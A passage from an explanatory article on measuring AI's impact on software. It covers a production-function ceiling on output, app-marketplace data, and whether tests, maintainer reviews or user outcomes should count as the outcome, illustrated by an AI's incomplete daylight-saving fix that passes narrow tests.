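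output = (0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

When A rises from 1 to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to only 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling under any weights as long as some human effort remains necessary. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer said some of the bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them.

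The researchers also counted new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four marketplaces, and a larger share of them now fails to find a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, because their only evidence of quality is the number of ratings or downloads. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which includes much of what professional developers produce.

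### Which measure is the outcome?

Suppose an AI is asked to stop a calendar program from losing appointments when the clocks change. It writes a fix that works in spring but fails in autumn. The tests check only a date in March, so the fix passes. A maintainer who has dealt with time zones before might spot the missing case and reject the fix. If a maintainer with 40 other changes to review merges it instead, the company releases it, and in October some people miss their appointments. A few complain, and a developer reverts the change.

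Of all these events, users care about the missed appointments. But an evaluator with the narrower question of whether an AI can meet a precise specification can treat the test result as the outcome, provided that the tests match the specification. An evaluator who wants to know how much work an AI will leave for maintainers can treat their decisions as the outcome, much as votes are the right outcome for a study of popularity.

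A maintainer's decision is a preference label, even though the project's history records it as an event. In METR's study, maintainers caught faults that the tests had missed. They are in a much better position to judge than the customers in the television shop, because they can inspect the code and know from experience what tends to go wrong later. They lose that advantage when they have too little time to inspect it.

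Releases and use are closer to what people want from software, but they are poor measures of an AI's work. Whether anyone uses a calendar app depends on its price, rivals and advertising as well as its code, and a fault in one change out of thousands will rarely affect how many people use it. In a count of releases, a trivial update weighs as much as a new product. None of these studies measures whether AI-written code works as intended over time.

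A company could collect such a record by drawing a random sample of changes merged a year ago, some written by people and some by AI, and having engineers who don't know the source of each change search it for faults. The sample would include faults that nobody had complained about, which a count of reverts leaves out. The review would also be expensive, because if 4% of changes from one source were faulty and 6% from the other, the engineers would need to examine about 1,900 changes from each to detect the difference.
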